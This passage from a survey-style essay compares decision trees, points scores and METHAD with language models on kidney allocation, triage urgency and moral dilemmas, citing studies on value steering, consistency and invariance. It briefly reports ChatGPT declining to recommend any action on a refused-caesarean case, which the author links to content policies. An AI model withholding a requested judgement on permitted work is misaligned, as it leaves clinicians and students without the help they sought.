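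To test whether their method could recover a known rule, Cousins and colleagues wrote programs that imitate decision-makers. One program gives a patient one point each for gaining more years of life than the other patient, having dependents, and having waited more than six years, then adds random noise. The two-step model recovered both the jump at the first dependent and the six-year threshold. Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for the logistic model and 68% for the tree.

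This test favours the two-step model, because the programs follow the kinds of rules it was designed to represent. With real participants, nobody has the true rule to compare against. The researchers could have asked participants whether they recognised the rules the model had learned about them, but leave such user studies to future work.

### What people said when someone asked

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 other members of the public about how they would allocate kidneys. Half described applying a threshold or similar transformation to a feature. One said that losing a parent was an enormous loss whether the patient had one child or two, and so considered only whether the patient had dependents, a rule the two-step model can represent.

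It is less able to reproduce another participant's rule, which was to compare years of life first and consider dependents only if the two patients were close on that. Like the hospital rule for Ana, Ben and Cleo, this rule can rank patients in a circle. A model that gives every patient a total can't do that, so it can only approximate the rule. This may be a fault for a psychologist who wants to reproduce the circle, but a hospital would have good reason to remove it.

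Other gaps concern the reasons behind a choice. Most participants thought time on the waiting list should count, but some saw it as a sign of urgency, some as a measure of how long the patient had suffered on dialysis, and others as a place in a fair queue. A model could give waiting time the same weight for all three groups, so no one could tell from the weight alone which reason a participant had. If a new treatment made dialysis painless, people who cared about suffering would presumably want to lower the weight, while people who cared about the queue would keep it.

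Four of the 20 changed their minds during the interview. One of them had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Many said that weighing features best described what they did, but they could give only rough rankings when the interviewer asked for weights. The weights in a fitted model may therefore be numbers that the person never had in mind.

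The interviewers concluded that rule-based models might need an "infeasibly large number of rules" to cover all moral situations, and that a model people can read does not necessarily reflect how they reason. Their evidence is limited because people's accounts of how they decide may be wrong, and each person judged only three pairs of patients, too few to compare those accounts with their choices.

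### METHAD

All of these models deal with one narrow choice. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) describes METHAD, a transparent system with a wider scope. Meier and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich published METHAD in 2022 to advise on whether doctors should go ahead with a proposed treatment. It relies on four principles that have dominated Western medical ethics for decades: doing good for the patient (beneficence), avoiding harm (non-maleficence), respecting the patient's decisions (autonomy) and distributing care fairly (justice).

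A user describes the case to METHAD with up to twenty numbers. These cover facts about the patient, such as age, health and perceived quality of life, and about the treatment, including its risks and how much it is likely to extend the patient's life. METHAD returns a number between 0 and 1, where 0.13 means strong opposition to the treatment and 0.97 means strong approval.

Between the inputs and the output lies a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which each node stands for a concept that a person can name. A link with a positive weight means that more of one concept increases another, and a negative weight means that it reduces it. In a common version of such maps, the value of node $j$ is

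$$a_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s\sum_i w_{ij}a_i}}$$

where $a_i$ is the value of a node that feeds into it, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link and $s$ sets how steeply the output responds. The program usually repeats the calculation until the values stop changing. METHAD learned its weights from example cases, and anyone with access to the map can compare them with what an ethicist would expect.

The inputs are also open to challenge. Perceived quality of life, for example, is the kind of criterion disability advocates warned about when Massachusetts wrote its ventilator rules.

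METHAD's answers matched those of human ethicists in 75% of cases outside its training data. Meier calls this good for a pilot study but says that clinical use would require much closer agreement. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how the ethicists' answers were distributed. If they approved most of the treatments, a system that always approved would also score well. The 75% also isn't comparable to the 90% for kidney choices, because each of those models learned from hundreds of answers by the person whose choices it predicted.

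### METHAD and ChatGPT on refusing treatment

Meier compares METHAD with ChatGPT using a case that Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave the chatbot in 2023, when it ran on GPT-4. A woman who is 36 weeks pregnant arrives at hospital in labour. The obstetrician says she needs a caesarean because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby, but she insists on a vaginal delivery.

ChatGPT wrote a paragraph on each of the four principles. Meier agrees with Rahimzadeh and colleagues that it handled beneficence and justice well, but he thinks it made serious mistakes on the other two. Its answer repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically advisable, and it implied that overriding her wishes for her own health would be ethically equivalent to overriding them to protect both her and the baby.

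Meier thinks this difference creates the dilemma. He holds that an adult who understands the consequences may refuse treatment that affects only herself, even if she will die without it. Ethicists call these Jehovah's Witness cases, after the religious group whose members refuse blood transfusions. When a refusal also endangers an unborn child, he thinks preventing harm may outweigh autonomy. In a 2016 committee opinion, however, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists told doctors to respect a pregnant patient's refusal if she is capable of making the decision. Even someone who agrees with the College can see that the two situations raise different questions, and ChatGPT's answer did not clearly distinguish them.

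METHAD also had the most trouble with cases in which patients refused a highly beneficial treatment. In nearly all its training examples, patients wanted the treatments that would do them the most good, so autonomy and medical benefit supported the same decision. There were too few refusals for METHAD to learn that a refusal can be decisive.

An example with invented weights shows how this goes wrong. Suppose three nodes feed directly into the recommendation. The treatment's benefit is 0.9 with a weight of 0.8, its risk is 0.1 with a weight of −0.6, and the patient's refusal is 1 with a weight of −0.4. The weighted sum is 0.72 − 0.06 − 0.4 = 0.26. With $s$ at 5, the output is 0.79, so the system recommends treating someone who has refused. If the weight on refusal is changed to −1, the output falls to 0.15.

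The Munich team corrected the behaviour by adding more training cases in which autonomy decides the outcome. Because the nodes have names, the team could also check the weights for signs of the problem. Someone using ChatGPT cannot do this, because its replies give reasons but not the calculation behind them.

Meier could not compare the two systems by score, because METHAD's inputs and outputs are numbers, whereas ChatGPT works in prose. METHAD always gives a recommendation but no argument for it. ChatGPT gave long arguments, but according to Rahimzadeh and colleagues it did not recommend an action "one way or the other". Meier attributes this behaviour, common among commercial chatbots, to their developers' content policies. He would like a tool that gives both a precise verdict and a verbal justification. Until one exists, he would use both systems for teaching and leave real decisions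 to people.

This comparison is a developer's test of his own system against one chatbot on one published case, and the model behind ChatGPT in 2023 is now several generations old. Meier warns that one model's faults may not appear in its successors. METHAD's difficulty seems more general, because any system that learns from past cases can miss an exception that is rare in them.

### How stable is a tree?

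A fixed decision tree always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but a learned one can change when its designers add new patients to the data and rerun the algorithm.

The ten patients from the earlier example show why. Asking whether the breathing rate exceeds 30 gave an average impurity of 0.17. Suppose that six of the patients are confused, that five of those six are emergencies, and that none of the other four is. Asking about confusion then also gives an average impurity of 0.17, so the two questions tie for first place. Now an eleventh patient arrives, an emergency who is confused and breathing 24 times a minute. The breathing question's score worsens to 0.26 and the confusion question's improves to 0.16, so the tree begins with confusion. If the new patient had instead been breathing fast and not confused, the tree would have begun with breathing. Every later question depends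 on how the first one divides the patients, so one person can change the whole tree.

Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, measured this effect on medical data. To compare two trees, they list every path from the first question to a decision, along with the range of values that leads down it. They then match the paths of one tree with those of the other in the way that minimises the total difference, and express that total as a percentage of the greatest possible distance between trees of that depth.

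In one example, the researchers predicted whether a sarcoma, a type of tumour, would return after treatment. A standard method trained on half the data produced a tree four levels deep that used five features. When retrained on all the data, it produced a tree two levels deep that used two features. The distance between the two trees was 11.21%, nearly as large as the 12.5% the researchers found when they randomly shifted a tree's cut-offs by an average of 50%.

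They also propose a way to find more stable trees:

1. Train many trees on random samples of the older data.
2. Train many more on random samples of all the data, old and new.
3. For each tree in the second group, measure its average distance from the first group and its accuracy on patients left out of training.
4. Discard any tree if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one.
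5. Choose from the remaining trees according to how much accuracy is worth giving up for stability.

In the sarcoma example, the trees chosen this way before and after the new data used the same features. One cut-off moved by about 7% of its range, and the distance was 0.18%.

Across six medical datasets, the most stable of the remaining trees was on average 38% closer to the earlier trees than the most accurate one was. Choosing the stable tree lowered AUC from 0.80 to 0.76, or 4.6%. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. The loss looks smaller when the stable tree is compared with a tree from the standard method, since the stable tree had the higher average AUC on three of the six datasets.

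These datasets also partly test Rudin's claim. The most accurate single tree beat a random forest on two of them and came close on a third, so the forest's accuracy did not always justify the loss of readability. But single trees can also be hard to read. Even the most stable ones averaged about 44 nodes, counting both questions and outcomes, whereas START uses five questions.

Bertsimas and Digalakis measured how much a tree's structure changes, because a doctor who has learned to trust one tree may not trust a very different one. Patients have more reason to care whether their own result changes. Trees with different questions can give nearly everyone the same result, and changing a single cut-off can affect a large group. The six datasets also concern medical outcomes, and nobody seems to have run the same test on trees trained on moral judgements.

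When trees are used for moral decisions, their instability raises the question of who should choose between them. Suppose two trees predict people's kidney choices equally well, but one uses patients' drinking and the other their past crimes. Rudin doesn't think having several good models is necessarily bad, since experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them. Here, though, picking one means deciding whether a patient's criminal record affects their treatment. An algorithm that picks whichever tree scores a fraction of a point higher would leave that decision to chance features of the data. A hospital could avoid this by publishing and defending each retrained tree as a new rule before using it.

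### Thirty breaths or thirty-one

Cut-offs cause a different kind of instability, even in trees that never change. START treats 30 and 31 breaths a minute differently, although no one believes that one extra breath makes much difference to a patient's chance of survival.

Measurement makes the problem worse. A responder in a hurry might count breaths for 15 seconds and multiply by four. Someone breathing steadily at 30 a minute takes seven and a half breaths in that time, so the responder counts seven or eight depending on when they start. A count of seven gives a rate of 28, which passes the breathing-rate question, and a count of eight gives 32, which means a red tag. The same responder can therefore give the same casualty two different tags within a minute, even though the tree always gives the same result for the same inputs.

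A logistic model would avoid the sudden jump, because its estimate of risk rises gradually with the breathing rate. But someone still has to choose a cut-off to turn that estimate into a coloured tag, and some patients will fall just on either side of it. A protocol can at least require more care near the boundary, for example a full-minute count if the first result is between 26 and 34, though responders may not have time for this.

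### Facts without a question

Learning better cut-offs doesn't help when the tree leaves out a relevant fact, because that fact can't affect the result. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a score used in courts, which doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that alongside the score, but she suspects that many don't know it has been left out. With a transparent model, they could see the omission and adjust for it themselves.

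The kidney studies could not measure how often this happens, because they described each patient by only four or five features and there was nothing else for a model to miss. The interviews suggest what a model might miss in real cases. Some participants wanted to know how old a patient's children were, whether someone with an addiction had sought treatment, or whether obesity had a genetic cause. A model without this information can't distinguish between two patients who differ only in these ways.

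Designers can add questions, but each one is another chance to record something wrongly. Rudin points out that if people make mistakes in 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one. If mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is about 73% for 130 entries, 18% for METHAD's twenty and 5% for START's five. A longer list also takes longer to complete, and it still covers only what its designers thought of.

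Suppose a tanker crash releases phosgene, an industrial gas that can leave people feeling well for hours before their lungs fill with fluid. A man who has inhaled it walks to where the responder points, so START tags him green. A paramedic who reads the warning sign on the tanker knows he needs close observation, but she can't record that in her answers to START's five questions.

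## Do language models handle moral nuance better?

If a paramedic at the tanker crash describes the scene to a language model, the description can include the word "phosgene", which START has no input for. Whether this leads to a better decision depends on three abilities that researchers can test separately. The model has to pick out the facts that matter, such as the sign on the tanker. Its decision has to change when those facts change, but not when only an irrelevant detail changes, such as the colour of the man's jacket. And because people disagree about values, the model should be able to apply the values its users specify, as Mistral-7B did in the case of the thief and the person who tried to stop the thief.

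A decision tree has the second and third abilities for whatever its designers wrote in, but it cannot pick out facts for itself.

### Picking out the facts

Few studies have tested whether language models can pick out the morally relevant details of a situation themselves. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. It counts only one that gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to extract those details. Almost all the others summarized the situation in a few sentences that highlighted what mattered. Snoswell and colleagues call this "moral packaging" and compare it to doing "99% of the work on behalf of the model". Only three papers tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information before deciding.

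The written case of the armed robber and the clerk already includes how badly hurt each of them is, who shot whom and how many patients the ambulance can take. A medic at a real shooting would have to find all this out amid shouting and radio traffic, and might load the first patient without learning of a second.

Packaging also makes it harder to compare language models with trees. Choosing which facts go into a prompt is the same job as choosing which questions go into a tree, so a test with packaged cases removes much of the advantage a language model is supposed to have.

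### Following a stated set of values

Hu and colleagues use 62 triage scenarios to test whether a model can apply values that someone else has chosen. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled the options in each as high or low on one of six attributes. The set includes 21 scenarios on utilitarianism, 12 on moral desert, 12 on continuing care (staying with a current patient), 8 on risk aversion, 6 on fairness, and 3 on protocol focus (sticking to the rules even when an exception seems sensible). The model receives instructions describing a target, such as high continuing care, and scores a point for choosing an option with that label.

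A model may favour one option regardless of its instructions. To counter this, Hu and colleagues use weighted self-consistency. They ask the model the same question five times with the target instructions and five times with the opposite ones. Each answer under the target instructions adds one vote to the option chosen, and each answer under the opposite instructions subtracts one.

Suppose the target is high continuing care, which means keeping the robber in the ambulance, but the model leans heavily towards the clerk. The votes might look like this:

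| | Keep the robber | Take the clerk instead |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers, high continuing care | +2 | +3 |
| Five answers, low continuing care | 0 | −5 |
| Total | 2 | −2 |

A simple majority of the first five answers would have chosen the clerk, but the weighted vote chooses the robber. With two options, the weighted vote always chooses the one that the model picked more often under the target instructions than under the opposite ones. The method therefore detects which way the instructions shift the model's answers, even if the shift is too small to overcome the model's leaning.

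The vote works less well when the instructions are irrelevant to the case. If the model chooses the robber 60% of the time under both sets of instructions, the two counts differ only by chance. They tie about a quarter of the time, and otherwise each option is equally likely to win, so the result doesn't reflect the model's slight preference for the robber.

The best model in the 2024 experiments was a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Without instructions about values, it matched the high targets 49% of the time and the low targets 51%. Instructions raised these figures to 80% and 76%, and the weighted vote raised them to 83% and 86%. Taking five answers under the target instructions alone did no better than taking one, so the weighted vote's improvement came from the subtraction. The standard errors are around four to seven points, so its three-point gain on the high targets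 could be due to chance. Falcon-7B stayed below 50% on both the high and low targets even with the weighted vote. All of these were small models from 2023, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

A model can choose the option labelled with a value without applying that value. In one scenario, a medic and an inexperienced assistant have six casualties. Under the first plan, they treat all six together, and each has a moderate chance of survival. Under the second, the medic treats three, who have a high chance, and the assistant treats the other three, who have a low chance. The dataset labels the second plan as risk-averse. If the chances are 50%, 90% and 10%, both plans save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less under the second (a standard deviation of 0.7 rather than 1.2), so the label fits the researchers' definition. Many people would probably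 call the first plan more cautious, because it gives everyone a reasonable chance. Llama 2 chose the second plan when instructed to be risk-averse, but mainly on the grounds that treating everyone together would lower overall survival. Someone with no aversion to risk would also accept that reason, because it concerns the average number of survivors.

In the robber case, the same model kept the robber, as instructed, and recommended calling another ambulance for the clerk, even though the scenario describes the medic as the only emergency medical technician in a rural community.

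### Changing the decision when the facts change

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how 22 models respond to changes in a case. They started with 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They used GPT-4o to write up to three variants of each dilemma and checked them by hand. One variant spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule ("to prevent greater loss of life"), one described the victims' suffering vividly, and one replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family.

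Each model answered every version 60 times, with three phrasings of the question and both orders of the options, so that differences in phrasing and order would average out. The effect of a variant is

$$\text{shift} = P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{variant}) - P(\text{break the rule} \mid \text{original})$$

If a model chooses to kill the gang leader in 18 of 60 answers to the original scenario and in 24 of 60 when the hostages are family, the shift is 10 percentage points.

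Nearly all the models shifted towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Models that followed the rule firmly in the original dilemmas shifted about as much as those that wavered. Sauter and Schirmer did these runs with the models' reasoning switched off, but a check with it switched on gave similar results.

A shift like this is evidence of nuance only if the variant adds something that ought to matter. Making the hostages family members adds a new fact, for example. But the variant that moved the models most on average only spelled out that killing the leader prevents deaths. That adds almost nothing, because the original dilemma already states that this is the only way to save the hostages, so it should hardly change the mind of someone who understood the original. Sauter and Schirmer did not test morally irrelevant additions, so the models may have shifted partly because there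 was extra wording, whatever it said.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, family ties had the largest effect (12 points), followed by vivid suffering (11) and spelled-out benefits (8). The researchers also checked whether the dilemmas that changed people's answers most also changed each model's answers most. A model could agree with people on the original dilemmas without shifting as they did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, compared with 65% for GPT-4o mini, but its shifts followed people's more closely on two of the three variants.

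The survey is too small to support much on this point. Each participant saw one version of each dilemma, so about 33 people answered each version if the researchers divided them evenly. When opinion is evenly split, two groups of that size will differ by ten percentage points or more about 40% of the time by chance. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would therefore match the measured shifts only loosely.

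Sauter and Schirmer also found a way to adjust how much a model shifts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they measured the average difference between the model's internal activity on the original dilemmas and on the variants. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model was answering made the shifts larger, and subtracting it made them smaller or reversed them. The method lowered scores on tests of general ability by one to three points. Choosing the multiple is similar to choosing a weight in a points score, because someone has to decide how much family ties should count. However, people can't tell from the multiple in advance how it will affect a particular case.

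### Who is responsible, and who gets the kidney

A model can also identify a fact as morally important and still give it no weight in the decision. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) adapted questions that an earlier study had put to people about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B drank heavily, smoked or abused drugs. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them with thinking mode both on and off, for 19 configurations in total.

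Asked how responsible Patient B was for the behaviour, the models averaged 4.43 on a five-point scale and people averaged 4.42. In a second set of cases, in which Patient B had since given up the habit, the models and people also had to decide who should get the kidney. People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time. Models with reasoning switched on did so 9.4% of the time, and models without it 24.7%. Most of the models' other answers left the decision to chance. The models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide by Patient B's behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people.

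Hosseini and colleagues also read the text that models wrote in thinking mode before answering. When a model had rated Patient B as highly responsible but still chose at random, the text usually mentioned this responsibility and then gave fairness or equal treatment as a reason to disregard it.

Whether the models got this wrong depends on the standard. A doctor who considered only medical status, as the WMA's 2006 statement required, would also have refused to penalise Patient B. People who think that what patients deserve should count will disagree. Either way, the results give little support to the idea that language models weigh the particulars of each case, because a one-line rule, "if two patients are medically equal, draw lots", would reproduce most of their choices.

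One detail, whether Patient B could have known the risk, affected the models more than it affected people. In some versions he knew the habit was dangerous, in some he could easily have found out, and in some he had no access to the information. People's ratings of his responsibility hardly changed. The models' ratings fell sharply when he had no access, and models without reasoning chose Patient A only 12.6% of the time, compared with 37.4% when he knew. The models gave similar ratings when someone had wrongly told him that the habit was safe. Many ethicists would say that a person who could not have known the risk is less to blame, but a test that scored models on agreement with people would have counted the models' lower ratings as a mistake.

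The averages also hide large differences between models. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. Claude Haiku with thinking switched off chose at random in every kidney and lung cancer case involving smoking, but gave a hip replacement to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. This difference may be reasonable, because the hip cases included the fact that smoking complicates recovery from surgery. Even so, a hospital that switched models could unintentionally change its policy on smokers.

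None of these models had instructions to consider desert, so the experiment measured their default values. They might well have given Patient A priority with such instructions.

### A direct comparison on insurance

Few researchers have tested a language model and an older kind of system on the same decisions. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on choices between insurance plans. It uses three invented customers with different risk tolerances: Alex (0), who avoids risk; Brie (0.5), who is moderate; and Chad (1), who accepts it. Each question described a household and four options, and the system had to choose the one that suited the customer.

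The older system used case-based reasoning, which means deciding by comparison with past cases. For each option, it found similar choices in its records, estimated how much risk tolerance the option reflected, and picked the option whose estimate was closest to the customer's level. It learned from 5,000 examples. GPT-4 and GPT-5 received no examples, only a description of the customer, and used Hu and colleagues' weighted vote. All three systems answered 1,000 questions for each customer:

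| System | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 0.892 |
| GPT-4 | 0.892 |
| GPT-5 | 0.895 |

The language models were almost perfect for Alex and Chad but noticeably worse for Brie, where case-based reasoning did better. Mainali and colleagues suggest that a moderate attitude to risk, like Brie's, is hard to describe without using words that also describe the extremes. The case-based system doesn't need a description because its target is a number, 0.5, and it could use 0.6 just as easily.

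The weighted vote may also have contributed. Alex and Chad are opposites, but Brie has no opposite, so the researchers subtracted votes using a mixture of Alex's and Chad's instructions. Suppose the right plan for Brie is one that Alex would also choose. Three of the five answers under Brie's instructions choose it, and two choose a different plan. Three answers under Alex's instructions also choose the right plan, and subtracting them reduces its total to zero. The other plan then wins with two votes, even though most of the answers under Brie's instructions were right. Mainali and colleagues did not vary the voting rule, so the size of this effect is unknown.

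The comparison is weak evidence about moral decisions, because it concerns how much risk people accept in their own insurance rather than whose claim is stronger. The answers counted as correct also came from a neural network that the researchers had trained to assign a level of risk tolerance to every option. The case-based system learned from examples of these answers, while the language models had to infer the pattern from a description, so matching that system's score was an achievement for them. The case-based system also isn't a decision tree. People can look up the past cases behind a choice, but they can't read its whole rule at once.

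### Tests of clinical urgency

Some triage tests involve no open moral question, even when their designers describe them as ethical. *TRIAGE* (Kirch, Hebenstreit and Samwald, 2024) gave six models 87 practice cases from training materials for START and its children's version, JumpSTART. Each case has one correct colour tag. For example, a drunk 21-year-old who is shouting that his arm hurts should be tagged green. All the models except Mistral-7B consistently did better than guessing. The models are now several generations old, so their scores have little bearing on current models.

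A more lasting finding is that instructions to follow utilitarian or duty-based ethics either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kirch and colleagues suggest that emphasising ethics can impair decisions in an emergency. A simpler explanation is that the answer key follows the START protocol, whose designers had already settled the moral question. A model that reasons about that question afresh will lose marks whenever it reaches a different conclusion.

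*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much larger study, also measured only urgency. It compared seven models with the doctors who had triaged 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki that uses the Emergency Severity Index. The models received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness if the doctor had recorded them.

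| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% |

Gemini has almost the same weighted kappa as DeepSeek despite far fewer exact matches, because that measure gives partial credit for near misses. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the doctors did, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level. The models also chose a clinic for each patient. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, with 67% right, but it did badly on the two destinations that depend on severity, the shock room and the fast track for minor cases.

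Some of the disagreement may not be due to model errors. The doctors could see the patients, while the models had only the notes. The doctors may also have been wrong, as US staff using this index often were in Sax and colleagues' study. But the researchers excluded answers in an invalid format, which a working hospital could not do. Nearly 10% of DeepSeek's answers were invalid in this way. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

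Moral decisions still depend on judging urgency correctly. A model told to treat the sickest patient first can match the hospital's values completely and still choose the wrong patient because it misjudges who is sickest. The moral tests remove this source of error by stating in the prompt how ill each patient is.

### Do people trust a system that shares their values?

DARPA's In the Moment programme tested whether medical staff would be more willing to rely on a system that decides as they would. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. Participants first answered triage questions that measured four tendencies: favouring patients who were not to blame for the situation, favouring their own unit, protecting their own safety, and searching for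 more casualties instead of staying with current ones. They then saw decisions from different versions of an AI system and rated how much they trusted each. One version was aligned to a target close to the participant's own tendencies, one was aligned to a target far from them, and a baseline version had no target.

Participants trusted a version more if its decisions were closer to their own, but the relationship was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the versions differed on one tendency and 0.23 when they differed on several, so similarity of values accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose which version to delegate decisions to, they preferred the aligned version to the baseline 85% of the time. These results are compatible because a small difference in trust can decide a choice between two otherwise similar systems.

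People's trust in a system that shares their values is not evidence that those values are good. A medic who favours casualties from his own unit may well prefer a system that does the same, but the wounded from other units would have reason to object.

The trial also did not compare language models with decision trees. The aligned and baseline versions both used language models, so the 85% shows only that medics preferred a language model with their values to one without them. A points score could use weights to represent the same four tendencies, and medics might have trusted it just as much, or more if they could read the weights. A trial could test this just by adding such a score to the versions that participants rate.

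## How stable are a language model's moral and triage decisions?

A medic who hands a decision to a system because it reflects his values also needs it to apply them the same way to every casualty. START does this by design. In September 2023, Franc and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could do the same. Five disaster-medicine doctors wrote nine prompts asking for a START tag, and the researchers submitted each prompt ten times with each of 391 written descriptions of casualties, producing 35,190 decisions. The model had to reply with only a colour, so it could not write out its reasoning first.

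The researchers analysed the results with a method from factory quality control, in which several workers measure the same parts several times with the same instrument. If one worker gets different readings from the same part, the instrument is inconsistent. If different workers get different readings, the result depends on who takes the measurement. The remaining variation comes from real differences between the parts. In this study, the casualties were the parts, the prompts were the workers and GPT-4 was the instrument.

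Repeats of the same prompt accounted for 14% of the variation in tags, differences between prompts for about 4%, and differences between casualties for 81%. With a perfect instrument, all of the variation would come from differences between casualties. Under the guidelines that Franc and colleagues cite, an instrument is inadequate if its own variation exceeds 30% of the total. The percentages above appear to be shares of variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Engineers usually apply the guidelines to standard deviations, and on that scale repeats and prompts together come to about 43%.

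All ten repeats gave the same tag for only 49.3% of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and casualty. In 2.8% of combinations, the casualty was tagged red in one repeat and black in another. Only 27 of the 391 casualties got the same tag all ninety times.

Overall, 63.9% of the tags were correct, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 72% depending on the prompt. The prompt with the most consistent answers was the second least accurate, at 54%.

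These results are now dated. The two specialists who independently applied START to the same descriptions for the answer key also disagreed at times, giving the same tag to only 88% of them.

### Repeat runs of newer models

Two studies from the summer of 2026 asked current chatbots the same medical questions more than once. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) submitted 50 cases in Chinese to six models, three times each, and sorted the advice into emergency care, a routine appointment or staying at home. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked three models 150 questions about breathing problems in two rounds, about ten days apart. They counted two answers as consistent if a patient would be expected to act the same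 way after reading either.

| Model | Questions | Runs | Consistent across all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Afu | Urology | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Urology | 3 | 94% |
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | Urology | 3 | 92% |
| DeepSeek V4 | Urology | 3 | 90% |
| Kimi 3.0 | Urology | 3 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Urology | 3 | 78% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | Breathing | 2 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Breathing | 2 | 89% |
| Grok 4.1 | Breathing | 2 | 85% |

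Agreement across three runs is harder than agreement across two, so the two halves of the table are not comparable. The table also cannot be compared directly with the 49.3% for GPT-4, which measures agreement across ten runs in which the model chose between four tags without giving an explanation. Still, these models clearly do not give different advice half the time.

The remaining variation occasionally matters a great deal. For three of the 25 urology cases that needed emergency care, Claude recommended something less urgent in at least one run. Kimi did so for one case, and the other four models never did. In most errors, the models confused a routine appointment with staying at home, a mistake that is usually less dangerous than missing an emergency.

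Xiao and colleagues used the public websites, where a company can change a model without telling users, so some changes between their two rounds may reflect model updates. They also point out that two answers can be consistent but unsafe. In the first round, the models rated 8% to 22% of the high-risk questions as less urgent than the reference standard did.

Newer models do not always give more repeatable answers. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, ran 45 real descriptions of symptoms ten times through each of 22 OpenAI models. Agreement between runs ranged from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.97, with no clear trend over time. Reasoning lowered agreement from 0.93 to 0.85 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.89 to 0.69 for GPT-5.1. A likely cause is that the software samples the reasoning as well as the answer, so one different word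 early on can lead to a different conclusion.

All of these studies concern urgency, but *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested moral verdicts. It used 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 96% of disputes, and DeepSeek V3 for 87%. People departed from their usual answer on contested kidney pairs 10–14% of the time, so the models don't look unusually erratic, although many of the disputes were probably easier to judge than those pairs.

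### The same dispute told differently

The Reddit study mainly tested invariance. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had another model rewrite each dispute in several ways and counted how often the verdict changed. Some rewrites made a small edit that should not matter, such as changing the weather. Others kept the facts but changed the viewpoint, either by telling the story in the third person or by keeping the first person and removing the forum's slang. The researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict without changing the text. In one version, the model had to explain before deciding instead of afterwards. In another, they moved the instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers normally put general instructions.

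| Model | Not the same in all three reruns | Trivial edit | New viewpoint | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

On average, trivial edits changed no more verdicts than asking the same question again. For GPT-4.1, however, they changed nearly twice as many. Changing the viewpoint had about three times the effect of a trivial edit.

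GPT-4.1 shows how much repeatability and invariance can differ. It was the most consistent of the four models when the prompt stayed the same, but it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to a different part of the prompt. The last two columns are based on 100 disputes per model, so each figure could easily be off by eight or ten points, which is far too little to explain the gap.

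It is harder to fault a model for changing its judgment when asked to explain first, because someone who thinks before answering may reasonably reach a different conclusion. The viewpoint results also leave some doubt. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten disputes and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict, but the rewrites removed the forum's vocabulary as well as changing the narrator. Readers of that forum mostly side with the person posting, so a model that has learned this may treat the vocabulary as a hint about the expected answer, although that would still be a poor reason to blame or excuse someone.

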